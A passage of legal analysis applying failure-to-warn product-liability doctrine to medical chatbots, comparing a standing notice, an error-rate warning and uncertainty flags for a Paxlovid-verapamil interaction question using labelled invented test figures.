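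In *Koken v. Black & Veatch* (2005), an insurer sought $9 million after a fire blanket melted and a generator was damaged. It had to defend specific warnings that it said should have been given. One was a label stating the blanket's rating of 1,000 degrees, but the court found no evidence that an ordinary worker would have known what that number implied about fire. The insurer's other proposed warnings also failed, and it lost. An error rate on a chatbot's screen could face the same objection if patients cannot tell what to do about it.

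Critics could object that a warning can be worded in many equally good ways, so making the claimant choose one is arbitrary. Twerski and Henderson reply that a definite proposal reveals its drawbacks, including how much it would distract from other warnings. Jotwell's reviewer agrees, arguing that the aim should be the best amount of information, not the most. A reader replying on the same page objects to Henderson's long campaign against the heeding presumption, which assumes that people would have followed an adequate warning. The reader doubts that working people would ignore a clear warning that a chemical causes cancer.

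Their proposal suits chatbots better than many other products. Twerski and Henderson cite a case in which more warnings would not have fitted on the handle of an electric drill. A chatbot can limit a notice about medicines to people who ask about them, and write it in the language they are using. That removes much of the problem that worries Twerski and Henderson, though a person with several medical questions could still see too many notices.

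An injured patient does not know the chatbot's error rate and so cannot put it in a proposed warning. If the patient can wait until discovery to propose one, their lawyers can first ask for the developer's test results. If the developer ran no tests, the lawyers could have experts test the model, provided that the version the patient used still exists. Courts could order developers to preserve it. If that version is gone, the patient could propose "we have not tested this chatbot on drug interactions", which needs no figure and would have been true. The rule would be unfair if it let a developer defeat a claim by running no tests.

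### Three warnings about Paxlovid and verapamil

Suppose a patient who takes verapamil for a heart condition catches Covid-19 and asks a consumer chatbot whether adding Paxlovid is safe. The chatbot replies that the two do not interact, as ChatGPT did in the 2024 study Etkin and Joralemon describe. The combination is dangerous because ritonavir, one of the drugs in Paxlovid, slows the body's breakdown of verapamil.

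That study judged nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers about medicines to be incomplete or wrong. Even for the model of the time, that figure would have made a poor warning, because it groups answers that omit a minor side effect with answers that miss a deadly combination. Etkin and Joralemon also cite a study of chatbot answers about the 50 most prescribed drugs in the United States. Among a group of answers already classed as risky, evaluators thought that more than a fifth could cause severe harm or death, but that share does not apply to all the answers. A developer needs to count dangerous errors separately and state which questions it counted them in.

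Suppose, with invented figures, that pharmacists check 1,000 of a current chatbot's answers about combining medicines and find 50 dangerously wrong. The developer considers three warnings:

- **Standing notice**, at the foot of every screen: "This chatbot can make mistakes. Check important information."
- **Error rate**, beside every answer about combining medicines: "In tests in October 2026, this chatbot got 1 in 20 questions about combining medicines dangerously wrong."
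- **Flag**, only on answers that the system doubts: "This answer may be wrong. Check with a pharmacist."

| Test of adequacy | Standing notice | Error rate | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the danger | Fails: names no subject | Passes: gives the subject and frequency | Partly passes: marks the answer but not the type of error |
| Seriousness | Fails: "mistakes" could mean spelling | Partly passes: "dangerously", but no injury named | Fails: no mention of injury |
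| Physical prominence | Weak: small and always there | Good, if the type is large enough | Good when it appears |
| Consequences of ignoring it | Fails: an instruction without a reason | Fails: no instruction to follow | Fails: an instruction without the danger |
| Means of delivery | Weak: reaches everyone, but away from the risky answer | Good: reaches everyone who asks about combinations | Weak: misses people whose wrong answers have no flag |
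| Accuracy | Weak: true but incomplete | Good for the version tested | Depends on how well the system detects errors |
| Clarity | Weak: leaves users to guess what is important | Good, though some people may misjudge the risk | Good |
| Consistency | Weak: a confident answer undercuts it | Better: the figure gives a reason to doubt the answer | Good, if the answer is also tentative |

These grades are judgments, and a jury could disagree. A developer would fairly point out, in defense of the standing notice, that the patient's question was obviously important and the notice told them to check. But the patient may have thought that asking the chatbot counted as checking, and the notice doesn't suggest that a pharmacist might know something the chatbot has missed.

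The error rate does best on scope and accuracy, but it doesn't tell the patient what to do. The flag gives an instruction at the right moment, but only when the system detects the problem. A better notice would combine the two: "In tests in October 2026, this chatbot got 1 in 20 questions about combining medicines dangerously wrong. Some combinations can kill. Ask a pharmacist before taking these together."

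The patient's lawyers could offer that text as their reasonable alternative warning, placed directly above the answer in the same type size. The developer might reply that it would then need similar notices about allergies, pregnancy and alcohol, but that reply is weak if each notice appears only with relevant questions and the tests found a serious problem in each area. The developer could also argue, as in *Koken*, that an ordinary person would not know what to make of "1 in 20". The notice's last sentence addresses this, because even a patient who ignores the figure can phone a pharmacist. Whether this patient would have done so is a separate question of causation, and the evidence about warnings is mixed.

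The chatbot's answers would also have to be consistent with the notice. An answer that begins "Yes, it is completely safe to take them together" would undermine the warning. The developer could require the chatbot to write "I did not find an interaction" instead. For a pair as well documented as this one, the developer could do better by having ordinary software look up both drugs in a checked list of interactions.

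### What the flag would catch

The flag depends on the system's ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose it flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then flags 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones. Patients therefore see 220 flags, only 30 of them on wrong answers, and 20 of the 780 unflagged answers are wrong.

A flagged answer has about a one in seven chance of being wrong, compared with one in 20 for all answers. That is a good reason to call a pharmacist before combining two drugs. But about six of every seven patients who call will learn that the chatbot was right, and some of them may not call next time. An unflagged answer still has about a one in 39 chance of being wrong. A patient used to flags may assume an unflagged answer is safe, and could then be worse off than with no flags.

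The missed errors may also be the ones that patients are least likely to question. If the system uses the model's confidence to decide what to flag, it will tend to miss confident errors, such as ChatGPT's report of no interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil. The developer should therefore disclose how well the flag works, for example: "We flag about 6 in 10 wrong answers about combining medicines. An answer without a flag can still be wrong." Without such a statement, the flags could create a false impression of safety, which the law on half-truths might cover.

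Flagging outputs at a lower level of doubt would catch more errors but add false alarms. A model that was better at telling its correct outputs from its errors would catch more errors with fewer flags, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Flagging system | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are deserved | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 30 of 220 (14%) | 20 of 780 (1 in 39) |
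| Flags at a lower level of doubt | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 40 of 420 (10%) | 10 of 580 (1 in 58) |
| Discriminates better | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 860 (1 in 172) |

If the flag is treated as a yes-or-no signal, the first two systems both have a discrimination score of 0.70. The second catches ten more errors but adds 190 false alarms. The third has a score of 0.90. It catches 15 more errors than the original and shows 80 fewer flags, so patients have more reason to act on a flag and to trust an answer without one.

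Even the third system leaves five dangerous answers unflagged in every 1,000, or 5,000 in every million, so the developer would still need the notice about combining medicines. It could make that notice less tiresome by considering which mistakes do harm. A patient wrongly told that two drugs don't interact has no reason to ask anyone, whereas one wrongly told that they do may leave out a medicine they need, but will often ask a doctor or pharmacist first. The developer could put the full notice on every answer that treats a combination as safe, whether or not the system doubts it, and save the flag for cases where the patient should not take the next dose until someone has checked.
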